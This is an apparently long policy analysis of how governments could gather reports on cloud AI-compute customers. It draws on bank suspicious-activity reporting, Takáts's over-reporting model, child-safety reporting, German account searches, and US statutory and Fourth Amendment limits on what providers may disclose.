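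Filing is cheaper than risking a fine, even when the suspicion is faint. Banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR, according to a Bank Policy Institute count reported in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, while FinCEN estimates 1.98 hours. At an illustrative $60 an hour, even 21.41 hours costs only about $1,300. That is less than the expected cost of a $25 million fine if there is more than about a 1 in 19,000 chance that the customer is a launderer and the authorities will find out.

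Bank supervision has also encouraged over-reporting. Baer (2017), who led a trade group for large banks, told Congress that examiners aren't allowed to know when a bank's report has helped an investigation, so they look at what they can count, such as alerts, reports and compliance staff. Until October 2025, FinCEN also encouraged banks to document each decision not to file. An analyst who closed a case without filing might therefore have had to justify the decision in writing, and might well have found it easier to file.

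### How more reports can catch fewer criminals

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models a bank that can pay to investigate a money transfer and an agency that learns only whether the bank reported it. The bank can't convey how strong its suspicion was, and nobody can reconstruct it later. The agency investigates harder when laundering is more likely, and it fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report.

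This example of the model uses invented numbers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's review is right nine times in ten. A review costs $100 and a report $1,000. If the bank reports only the transfers that look suspicious, it reports 180, of which 90 are laundering. Suppose the agency then uncovers the truth in 80 percent of the reported cases. If the bank reports everything, only one report in ten concerns laundering, so the agency puts a fifth as much effort into each and its success rate falls to 16 percent.

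| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $19,000 | Doesn't look | 0 | 16 |
| About $160,000 to $4.2 million | Reports what looks suspicious | 180 | 72 |
| Above $4.2 million | Reports everything | 1,000 | 16 |

Between the first two ranges, the model has no stable outcome. The upper limit comes from the transfers that the bank has checked and thinks innocent. About 1 in 82 of these is laundering, and the agency, which barely investigates unreported transfers, would uncover about 1 in 51 of those. The bank can expect about one fine for every 4,200 such transfers it leaves unreported. A report costs $1,000, so when the fine exceeds about $4.2 million, the bank saves money by reporting them all. The agency then has 1,000 reports and catches no more launderers than it did with none.

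Takáts mainly proposes lowering the fines without removing them, since a bank that faces no fine has no reason to look for suspicious transactions. He also suggests promising banks with good reporting records that they won't be fined for some period. His least familiar proposal is to charge banks for each report. In the example, a $1,000 fee would double the cost of reporting and raise the upper limit on fines to $8.4 million. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, because the fee is meant to make each bank think before filing.

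He also concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, though legislators tend to raise them. An agency that takes a crime more seriously investigates unreported transfers harder, so not reporting becomes riskier for the bank even if the fine stays the same.

Takáts (2006) set out his evidence in an early draft. Fines and restitution in money laundering cases rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks' annual SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, but federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This pattern fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because much else changed after the attacks of September 2001, including what federal investigators spent their time on. Takáts called the evidence scattered.

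A better-designed test gave a different result. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared how reporting changed at Italian banks after an inspection with how it changed at banks that were not inspected. Inspected banks reported more, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts, who expects pressure to help up to a point, because Italian banks may not have reached that point and an inspection is not the same as a very large fine.

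### Who uses 4.8 million reports

American firms filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Nobody knows what share of them proves useful. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track this, so FinCEN can't tell banks which reports helped.

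The 4 percent in the banks' survey is probably too low, because it counts only the reports that led an investigator to contact the bank. An investigator who finds everything she needs in the database has no reason to call. In an earlier GAO survey of six federal agencies, more than 72 percent of staff had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Lormel (2018), a former FBI official, told the Senate that the reports were essential to national security and warned against changes that would weaken them.

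Users searched FinCEN's database 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. That total doesn't show how many reports a person read, because more than 61 million of the searches came through agencies' own connected systems and many were probably automated. Case figures from the tax agency's criminal investigators are more informative. Of the cases they opened that year, 88.6 percent had at least one bank filing about the main suspect, but only 11.7 percent began with a filing. About nine in ten of those began with a SAR. By the agency's figures, then, a SAR started about one case in ten, although the investigators' chief, Guy Ficco, calls the data "often the first signal that something isn't right" in Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*.

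Takáts and the investigators are largely describing different uses of the same reports. In his model, the agency uses reports to choose whom to investigate, so every weak report makes the choice harder. An investigator who already has a suspect's name can search for it and never see the irrelevant reports. A weak report from six years ago may supply a second bank account or the name of a business partner. Over-reporting does the most damage when the agency is looking for people it doesn't already know about. Even when investigators search by name, the bank still pays for each needless report, and an innocent customer still ends up in a police database.

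### What the Treasury is changing

In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators issued guidance meant to cut low-value work. The Treasury official in charge, John Hurley, wanted reports that help investigators, without "overwhelming the system with noise". Banks no longer need to write down why they decided not to file a SAR. Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* calls this a reversal of longstanding guidance. Deposits close to $10,000 don't require a SAR unless the bank suspects the customer is avoiding the cash report. Banks also don't have to run a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued.

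The 2026 proposals, which are not yet final, go further. In April, FinCEN proposed to concentrate enforcement on banks that never set up a proper program. A bank that had one would generally face action only for a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it, as Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* explains. In July, the Federal Reserve proposed a similar distinction between systemic flaws and isolated shortcomings (Campbell, 2026, in *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation*). These changes would come close to Takáts's first remedy by lowering the expected penalty for a single missed launderer while leaving it high for a bank with failures as broad as TD's.

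Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said in September that the department might raise the dollar thresholds for reports and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Higher thresholds would help only somewhat. FinCEN calculated that doubling the SAR threshold would have cut filings by 21 percent in 2018.

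*FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a November proposal that would let banks open new accounts for a company without identifying its owners again each time. None of these measures includes a charge for reports. Banks have an obvious interest in weaker supervision, and *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether the overhaul will make supervision smarter or merely weaker.

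### Internet companies already file reports

Child-safety reporting by internet companies is a closer precedent for cloud providers than banking is. US law requires internet companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it on their services. Since 2024, the requirement has also covered online enticement and child sex trafficking. The reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, almost all from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Five companies filed more than three-quarters of them.

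Many of these reports have a clear trigger but can still lack the facts an investigator needs. NCMEC gives companies a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and software can recognize a copy without anybody judging the user. Yet more than 10 percent of industry reports had too little information for NCMEC to determine where the offense took place. Amazon's AI division filed over 1.1 million reports after detecting possible abuse images in data for training AI models. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, these reports "contained no actionable information", so nobody could use them to look for an offender or a child.

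NCMEC helps police cope with the volume by sorting the reports. In 2025 its staff and software picked out more than 53,000 that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger, about 1 in 400. It marked over 4.5 million as informational, because they gave too little detail or involved an image that many people had already reported. It also tells companies when their reports are consistently poor and publishes the names of the worst performers. Amazon's AI division, Grindr and X.AI were on the 2025 list, and NCMEC saw significant improvements from all three in early 2026.

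FinCEN can give banks much less feedback, because it rarely learns what became of a SAR. Like Takáts's fee, public criticism may also deter some useless reports by penalizing the sender.

A rise in reports does not always mean that firms are reporting too much. Reports of child sex trafficking increased by 323 percent in 2025, after the 2024 law made them compulsory, and NCMEC thinks they now give a more realistic picture of the crime. Before the law, companies had presumably not been reporting some cases that were worth reporting.

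### Reporting a suspicion or reporting a number of chips

A provider's suspicions are usually less reliable than a bank's because the provider sees less of what its customers do. In the model, poor information lowers the fine at which a firm starts reporting everything. If reviews in the earlier example were right seven times in ten instead of nine, that fine would fall from $4.2 million to about $300,000. Under the 2024 proposal, the maximum penalty on the Singapore company's order would be about $26 million, well above either amount.

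How much providers over-report also depends on what triggers a report. A rule can require one when the provider suspects something, or when a customer passes a threshold in a quantity the provider already measures, such as chips rented or operations performed. With a measurable trigger, the provider gains nothing by reporting customers below the threshold, because nobody can punish the provider for misjudging them.

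| Proposal or rule | What triggers the report | Risk of defensive filing |
|---|---|---|
| Red-flag reports, on which Commerce asked for comments in 2024 | Signs such as odd documents or unusual activity | High |
| Gottheimer's January 2026 draft | Customer is "associated" with a foreign entity of a listed kind | High, because the draft doesn't define the word |
| AI training reports in the 2024 proposal | "Knowledge" of a deal that could result in training a large model | Moderate: the model would have a technical definition, but "could" is broad |
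| Egan and Heim's scheme | Computing threshold, then the government's description of high risk | Low for the first step; depends on the wording for the second |
| Cloud Security Act, voluntary version | Provider's own suspicion | Low, because silence carries no penalty |
| January 2026 license rule | Intended user is in, or has its headquarters or parent in, a listed country | Low |

Even a fairly technical rule can invite defensive filing. Under the AI training reporting rule, a provider would have been liable for failing to report a training run it should have known about. But it might know that a customer had rented 5,000 chips without knowing why. The simplest way to avoid liability would have been to report every customer renting enough chips to train a model covered by the rule, including those only running finished models for the public.

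People can evade a measurable trigger by staying below it. The US government introduced SARs partly because launderers split their cash into deposits below the reporting limit, and a customer can split a chip order in the same way. If officials set the limit too low, reports pile up unread, as happened with the cash reports. Investigators accessed only about 5.4 percent of those over ten years, according to GAO.

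For large AI orders, though, a size threshold seems a better trigger for reports than suspicion. There are few such customers, so an agency could look at every one, and reporting them all would not single anyone out as a suspect. The provider could add a note about anything odd. If officials limited how many customers a provider could mark as urgent each year, the mark would stay informative, because using it on a harmless customer would leave one fewer for a dangerous one.

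Hackers rent too little computing power to reach any sensible reporting threshold, so reports about them would have to rest on suspicion, and there could be many. A provider that opened a million accounts a month and reported 1 percent of them would file 120,000 reports a year. Making reports voluntary, or requiring them only for confirmed attacks, would produce far fewer.

The November 2026 remote access rule uses licenses instead of reports. A provider unsure about the Singapore company's parent could apply for one to be safe, but it might lose the order while it waited. That risk discourages needless applications, much as Takáts's fee would. With a $13 million order at stake, though, the provider may prefer to trust the customer's papers and not apply. If it could instead file a report and start work the same day, it would lose almost nothing by reporting, and BIS would at least have the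 holding company's name on file if intelligence about its owner turned up later.

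## Should agencies ask about named customers or receive data on all of them?

If BIS learned next spring who owned the fictional Singapore company's holding company, it would immediately want to know which providers were renting chips to the company. It could do a targeted lookup, sending providers the company's name and asking whether they rent to it. If providers had already sent BIS records on all their customers, or on a broad class of them, BIS could search those records itself. This second method, a bulk transfer, requires firms to hand over data before anyone suspects the customer. Governments have long used both methods with banks.

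### Asking every bank about a name

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law of 2001, lets investigators ask nearly 14,000 financial institutions about a suspect. US federal, state and local law enforcement agencies can make requests, as can agencies in the European Union, but every request goes through FinCEN. The requesting agency must certify that its investigation is based on credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing (FinCEN, 2025).

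Every two weeks, FinCEN posts approved names on a secure website, with addresses and other identifying details. Banks look for accounts that each suspect held in the past 12 months and for other transactions in the past six months. They have two weeks to report a match and don't reply if they find none. A match only shows the investigator where to look, and she needs a subpoena or another legal order to get the documents.

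FinCEN counted 1,065 requests from 114 agencies in fiscal 2025, covering 6,883 people and companies. The banks returned 64,259 matches, a little over nine per name. If every institution searched for every name, they ran about 96 million searches, and about one in 1,500 found a match. FinCEN doesn't publish how many matches were the right person or company. Use of the system is growing. It handled 9,091 requests between late 2002 and 23 June 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026), and more than a tenth of them came after the start of September 2025.

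A similar system for the cloud would have to include resellers, because only the reseller may have the Singapore company's name. It would also have to be faster, because an answer could take four weeks if the request just missed a posting. By then the company would have used about 15 percent of its six months, and a hacker would long since have moved to another server. Names would also be hard to keep secret. FinCEN's system has 20,095 contacts at the banks, and an intelligence agency would hesitate to show that many cloud employees a name from an intercepted call, since some of them might know the customer.

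### Searching the banks' own files

Germany avoids both the delay and the exposure by letting officials directly search a standard file that banks have had to keep on their accounts since April 2003. According to the English text of the banking act published by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, the file contains the account number, the dates the account opened and closed, the names and birth dates of the holder and anyone else who can draw on it, and the name of any separate beneficial owner. The file does not include balances or payments.

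The financial regulator, BaFin, retrieves entries for its own supervision and for other authorities, such as law enforcement agencies. The Federal Central Tax Office does the same for tax offices, welfare agencies and others. The two agencies hold no copy of the data, and neither the bank nor its customer notices a search, according to PASS Consulting's *PASS Account Retrieval Service for banks*, which advertises software for complying with the law.

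Officials use the system heavily. In 2023 the tax office ran 1,403,581 searches and BaFin ran 431,843, according to *Anzahl und Entwicklung von Kontoabfragen durch Behörden*, the German government's answer to questions from members of parliament. Germany introduced the searches after the attacks of September 11 to fight money laundering and terrorist financing, but bailiffs, who collect unpaid debts, made 60 percent of the tax office's searches in 2023. Bailiffs gained access in 2013, and since late 2016 they have been able to use it to collect debts under 500 euros. Their searches rose from 186,699 in 2015 to 498,722 in 2017. The government warns that it has changed its counting method over the years, so the figures may overstate long-term growth.

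Targeted lookups can therefore spread to new purposes almost as easily as bulk data can. An American investigator must certify credible evidence of a serious crime and wait two weeks, which keeps the number of requests low. A German bailiff has to meet a much lower standard. The technology site Basic Tutorials reported that the German government did not know what the searches had achieved, because the authorities that receive the results don't report back to the tax office.

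### Reports on everyone

American banks, casinos and money-transfer firms must report every customer who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. These currency transaction reports name the person and describe the transaction. Most concern lawful business, and grocery shops, restaurants and gas stations are among the businesses that appear most often. FinCEN received 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal 2025, more than four times the number of suspicious activity reports.

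Investigators never open most currency transaction reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that during 2023 investigators accessed less than 3 percent of the reports filed since 2014, even counting the copies that some agencies keep in their own systems. Older reports have had more time to become useful, yet by the end of 2023 investigators using FinCEN's portal had opened only 7.6 percent of those from 2014.

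Investigators still value the reports. GAO estimated that 96 percent of law enforcement agencies had used them in the previous three years and that 91 percent considered them important. But about 64 percent of agencies could have worked just as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead. Only 25 percent could have done so with section 314(a) requests, presumably because agencies can search data already on file in seconds and without a certificate.

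Australia collects far more. Its financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, requires a report on every transfer of money into or out of the country, whatever the amount. It received 232 million such reports in the year to June 2025, about 636,000 a day, according to its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), compared with over 450,000 suspicious matter reports a year. The 4,801 people in 42 agencies who can use its data ran more than 10 million searches. The government plans to replace the transfer reports with a new system but has delayed the change until 2029, according to Mondaq.

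The usefulness of a bulk file also depends on its coverage. In early 2024, FinCEN began to collect the names of companies' beneficial owners, which providers struggle to get. In March 2025 it exempted about 99 percent of the entities that had been required to report. Searches by the six federal agencies in its pilot had already fallen sharply in October 2024 and stayed generally low through March 2026, according to GAO (2026). FinCEN blamed lawsuits and changes to the program as well as the exemption.

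### Why most alarms would be false

An agency that received data on every cloud customer would be tempted to run software over all of it to find customers whom nobody yet suspected, as well as searching for known names. Even very good software would produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 customers are dangerous, and that a screen catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 90 dangerous customers. It also flags 1 percent of 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged customers are dangerous, or 0.9 percent. In general,

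share of flags that are right = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the share of customers who are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous customers the screen catches, and *f* is the share of harmless customers it wrongly flags. The result is poor because *b* is only 0.0001. For half the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless customer in 11,000.

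Screening a group where dangerous customers are more common helps much more than slightly improving the screen. The table uses invented numbers to show the same screen applied to narrower groups.

| Customers screened | Number | Dangerous | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Companies with sizable accounts | 50,000 | 60 | 54 | 499 | 10% |
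| Large renters of AI chips | 2,000 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 48% |

If an analyst needs two working days to investigate each flag, clearing the list for all customers would take about 90 people working for a year. One person could clear the list for large renters in four months, but 80 of the 100 dangerous customers are outside that group. Most of those 80 would probably be hackers on small servers, and the agency would need another way to find them, such as tracing an attack back to its source.

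The agency could also run a second check on everyone the first one flagged. If the second check were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, 81 dangerous customers and about 100 harmless ones would still be flagged, so 45 percent of the flags would be right. But the mistakes are usually related. For example, being owned through a holding company may cause an honest start-up to fail both a check on its ownership and a check on its source of funds.

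A targeted lookup avoids most of this problem because the agency starts with a suspect instead of trying to infer danger from customers' behavior. The agency can still confuse two companies with similar names.

### What lookups miss and bulk data expose

A lookup can't find a customer nobody has thought to ask about. Without an intercepted call or an informant, no agency would send providers the name of the Singapore company. With bulk data, an agency could find the company without a tip, for example if it shared a director, bank account or login address with a company already on the Entity List that used a different provider. Neither provider could see that link alone. Agencies could also detect split orders and search old records whenever new intelligence arrived, even if the provider had gone out of business.

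A single file on everyone is also a target for theft. FICOBA, the French national register of bank accounts, covers more than 300 million accounts. From late January 2026, an intruder used one official's stolen login to look through part of it, according to *Accès illégitimes au fichier national des comptes bancaires (FICOBA)* (2026) by DGFiP, the French tax authority. The official worked outside the tax authority, and the access lasted until 13 February, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The Record's *Attackers breach France's national bank account database* reports that the intruder may have reached 1.2 million accounts. The register holds names, addresses and account numbers but no balances, which limited the damage, and the tax authority detected the intrusion itself.

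A register of all cloud customers might do more harm if it were leaked or stolen than records on a few named customers would. It would show how many chips each company was renting, which competitors and foreign governments would like to know. If it also recorded which customers the agency had flagged, an embargoed buyer could learn which of its front companies were still safe to use.

Keeping the data at the banks, as Germany does, leaves no central database for a thief to copy. That wouldn't by itself have stopped the French intruder, who logged in as an authorized user and ran searches. If a thief stole a German official's login, the banks might not notice, because the system hides searches from them. A similar system for cloud customers would need someone other than the searching agency to review a log of who had searched for whom.

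Other agencies also find new uses for data on everyone. FinCEN lets 464 federal, state and local agencies search its reports, and investigators have used the cash reports in cases of tax and benefits fraud. Those uses are worthwhile, and the public may well approve of them. Cloud customers would find it harder to accept an agency collecting their records to catch hackers and then using them in a tax audit or a trade dispute.

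### Reporting only the large customers

A threshold is a compromise between asking about one customer and collecting data on all of them. For example, providers could send BIS a monthly record of every customer renting chips with a combined TPP of 1.2 million or more, a tenth of the level at which the November 2026 remote access rule can require a license. The record would give the customer's name and registration number, its declared owners, any reseller, and the type and number of chips. It would contain none of the customer's code or data, and a provider could produce it from its billing system.

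That threshold equals 76 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which rent for about $164,000 a month at $3 per chip-hour. Hardly any individuals or small firms would reach it, though nobody has published a count of the customers who would. The Singapore company would appear in the first month's report. If it rented 512 chips from each of two providers, both would report it, and BIS could add the two amounts to get 16 million TPP, which is above the license threshold. To avoid being reported, the company would have to spread its 1,024 chips over at least 14 providers.

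Customers can avoid cash reports by splitting their cash among several banks. A bank must add up a customer's cash deposits each day, but it doesn't know about deposits at other banks. Threshold reports still force criminals to behave in ways that others may notice. Banks record more than 900,000 instances a year of customers apparently breaking up their cash to avoid a report. Similarly, a buyer who split training across 14 cloud contracts would train much more slowly, have 14 sets of paperwork and could face difficult questions on each contract.

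Officials would have to keep the threshold up to date. The Treasury set the $10,000 limit for reporting cash transactions in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. By 2023 the equivalent was about $72,880, and GAO calculated that an adjusted limit would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Chips improve much faster than prices rise. About 30 Blackwell B200s already reach 1.2 million TPP, so within a few years a fixed number could cover thousands of ordinary businesses. A scheduled review, perhaps once a year, would help.

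The reports would also need a common way to identify customers. GAO found that fewer than half of cash reports include a standard code for the customer's line of business, and banks complained that the rules for adding up related transactions were unclear. Company registration numbers would let BIS match most cloud customers across providers, but would not reveal links between front companies.

### Leaving the other records with providers

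For the many customers below the threshold, providers could keep identity records in a standard format, as German banks do. An agency with a suspect's name could then search every provider's records in minutes instead of waiting weeks for replies. It would receive only the matching entries.

Writing the software would be a small expense for Microsoft and a larger one for a neocloud with 50 employees. The format might have to include more than names, because a hacker can sign up under a false name. Bank card numbers, email addresses and login addresses would be more useful for tracing an attack, but would also let an official learn more about harmless customers.

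The limits on what officials may search for would matter as much as where the records are kept. If an agency could ask every provider to list all customers with a Singapore address, it could copy most of a bulk database one query at a time. German court rulings forbid mass queries and searches without a concrete reason, and a cloud system could build in that rule by accepting only the name or identifier of a particular customer. The agency would then have to suspect someone before searching, so it would still miss a small customer whom nobody had noticed.

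## What does the law allow providers to hand to government agencies?

An American cloud provider would probably break the Stored Communications Act of 1986 if it sent BIS a list of its large customers without a legal demand or the customers' consent. The act covers companies that offer electronic communications or remote computing to the public. Cloud providers fall under remote computing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022).

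### What a provider may volunteer

The act protects content more strictly than records. Under the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, a provider may not knowingly give a customer's content to anyone, or their records to any government agency. It may give the records to anyone else. Two providers can therefore tell each other who rents their chips, if antitrust law allows it, but neither can tell BIS.

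There are exceptions that let a provider pass on records with the customer's consent, to protect its own rights or property, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A provider whose customer is attacking its network can usually report the hacker, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, while it remains in force, also protects such reports. None of these exceptions covers the fictional Singapore company, which pays its bills and attacks nobody. If a sales manager decided after a month that the company was a front, she could close its account but probably couldn't give BIS its name. She might have been free to do so if she had turned the company away at the start, because an applicant is arguably not yet a customer. The Cloud Security Act, the June 2026 bill on voluntary reports, seems meant to close this gap.

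Licensing is easier to reconcile with the act than reporting suspicions is, because a customer that wants its provider to get a license has good reason to consent to BIS seeing its name.

The Justice Department thinks providers may also share aggregate data that reveal nothing about any particular customer. Most of the information on the annual form in the 2024 proposed identification rule would have met that condition. But providers would also have had to report details of each unverified account, which might have revealed something about a particular customer even without the customer's name.

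### What an agency can demand

An agency that wants more has to use one of the legal tools in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*.

| Tool | What the agency must show | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an inquiry; no judge approves it in advance | Name, address, session times, length and types of service, network addresses, means and source of payment |
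| Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | Other records, such as detailed usage logs |
| Warrant | Probable cause | Content as well, such as code, training data and models |

The subpoena list covers nearly the same information as the minimum identity data in the 2024 proposal, so BIS, which can issue administrative subpoenas, could already get most of that data about a named customer. BIS does not have to tell the customer. It can also ask a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and then another 90, while it prepares its demand.

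Agencies have a harder time getting usage records to judge risk. The number of chips a customer rents might count as a type of service, but minute-by-minute measurements almost certainly don't, so the agency would need a court order to get them. A judge can issue one only for a criminal investigation, and an official trying to forecast whether the Singapore company will divert computing to an embargoed buyer may have no crime to investigate yet.

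The text of the law also lets an agency get content from a cloud provider with a subpoena or a court order if it notifies the customer first. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states, has required a warrant for email content, and few prosecutors would now risk seeking content without one.

### Could emergency powers override the act?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the legal basis of the 2024 proposal, lets the president regulate foreign transactions in a declared emergency and demand reports about them, such as the proposed reports on AI training. The government could argue that a provider obeying such a rule isn't disclosing records voluntarily. But the Stored Communications Act lets agencies require records "only when" they use one of the procedures it lists, and an emergency regulation is not among them. The Stored Communications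 Act is also the later and more specific of the two laws, which usually counts in its favor when judges reconcile statutes. No court appears to have decided the question.

The emergency powers law also bars the president from regulating or prohibiting, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" such as films, publications and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Commerce's restrictions on companies that served the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, including its internet hosts. A provider could use the same argument against an order to close a foreign news site's account. The argument would be much weaker against a duty to identify customers, because that duty doesn't stop anyone from publishing. Whether a trained AI model counts as informational material is an open question.

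### What the Constitution protects

Congress could settle the statutory conflict with a short amendment, but the amended law would still have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Both customers and providers can invoke the Fourth Amendment, and providers have the stronger case when the government seeks ordinary business records.

In United States v. Miller (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no protected privacy interest in his bank's records of his checks and deposits, because he had shared the information with the bank. By the same reasoning, the Singapore company's name, declared owners and bills are the provider's records, and the company can't object if an agency obtains them.

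In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court refused to apply this "third-party doctrine" to a phone company's records of a suspect's movements. Investigators had obtained the records with a court order under the Stored Communications Act, but the Court held that they needed a warrant. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court distinguished these records from bank records, partly because nobody can carry a working phone without creating a record of their movements.

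The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had used a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search for every phone within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. Google first supplied anonymous location data, the officers narrowed the list twice, and Google then identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held 6–3 that obtaining his location data was a search. It rejected the government's arguments that a couple of hours of data were too little to matter and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching on Google's location history. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in that data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

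For cloud customers, *Chatrie* matters most for the content they store. The Court compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which a user reasonably regards as his own even when they are on Google's servers. A start-up could make the same argument about its code and models. Because accessing even a small amount of protected data now counts as a search, an agency could hardly argue that a quick look at a customer's files was too brief to be one.

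The decision leaves *Miller* in place, since the Court again treated bank records and dialed phone numbers as a different kind of information. As Paul, Weiss points out, the Court also left open whether the geofence warrant was valid, so the lower courts still have to decide how far one warrant can cover many people who aren't under suspicion. Their answer will affect any agency that wants a warrant for the content of every account showing some suspicious pattern.

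Detailed readings of chip activity fall between billing records and customer content. A court might treat them as the provider's measurements of its own machines, or as information about the customer's work, particularly if software can infer from them what the customer is training. A company would have a weaker claim to Fourth Amendment protection than a person whose phone records his visits to a doctor. A foreign company's claim would be weaker still, since the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the amendment didn't protect a Mexican citizen with no voluntary ties to the United States against a search of his homes in Mexico.

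### What providers can refuse

Providers can raise objections that their foreign customers can't. The records belong to the provider, so when a law requires it to hand them over, it can claim that the demand is an unreasonable search.

Banks challenged rules that made them keep customer records and report large cash transactions, but the Supreme Court upheld the rules in California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974). The Court didn't decide the depositors' objections to the domestic cash reports, because none of the depositors had shown that they had made a large cash transaction. Justice Lewis Powell, who joined the majority, warned that significantly extending the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions.

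In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck down the inspection rule by 5 votes to 4 because hotels could not contest a demand before a neutral official without risking punishment. Requiring an administrative subpoena would have been enough. Congress could therefore probably require cloud providers to keep identity records, but it would have to let them challenge an agency's request before fining them for refusing.

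New York City's 2018 law on short-term rentals is the closest parallel to a bulk transfer of cloud customers' data. It required Airbnb and its competitors to send the city monthly data on every booking in New York, including the hosts' names, addresses and fees. In January 2019 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, blocked the law before it took effect. He found that the companies were likely to win their Fourth Amendment claim, because the city was demanding huge numbers of their records without suspecting particular hosts. The city settled in 2020 and adopted a narrower law that required quarterly reports and left out homes rented for only a few days.

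Judge Engelmayer's ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts, but together with *California Bankers* it suggests that the size of the demand matters. A monthly report on customers renting 76 or more H200 chips would resemble the cash reports that the Supreme Court accepted, while a monthly copy of every account would resemble New York's law. The government would have a stronger reason than New York had, because it would be protecting national security rather than enforcing housing rules, and courts often defer to national security claims.

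### When a provider becomes an agent of the state

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a provider doesn't violate it by inspecting customers' files on its own initiative. The amendment does apply if the government is behind the inspection. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed but didn't require railroads to test some employees for drugs. The Court treated these optional tests as government searches because regulators had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that they wanted the tests done and intended to share the results. It upheld the tests as reasonable.

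Congress avoided this problem in the law on reporting child sexual abuse material, which expressly doesn't require internet companies to look for it. Appeals courts have generally held that a company scanning its users' files for its own reasons is not an agent of the state. But in 2016 a federal appeals court treated NCMEC, the clearinghouse that receives the reports, as part of the government. It held that NCMEC's staff had conducted a search by opening email attachments that the internet company had not examined. Governments therefore can't count on avoiding the Fourth Amendment by sending cloud reports through a private body set up to receive them.

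A rule requiring providers to count chips or read their own power meters would carry little Fourth Amendment risk, because they would be measuring their own equipment. A duty to scan customers' code would make providers search on the government's behalf, so the government would need a warrant or a very good reason not to have one. The 2024 proposal's exemption for providers that watched for red flags is harder to classify. If a provider had opened customers' files to earn the exemption, a defendant could have cited *Skinner* to argue that the government was responsible for the search.

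A successful challenge would mostly matter in a criminal trial, where a judge can exclude the evidence. Courts seldom exclude evidence from civil proceedings, so an agency might still use the same evidence to refuse a license.

### Intelligence agencies and section 702

Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has also let intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud companies to turn over the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the procedures once a year but doesn't approve each target. The agencies pick targets by identifiers such as email addresses and had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

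Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has covered cloud providers from the start. In April 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). This addition covers companies that only house other firms' servers. Congress excluded hotels and similar public accommodations, dwellings, community facilities and restaurants.

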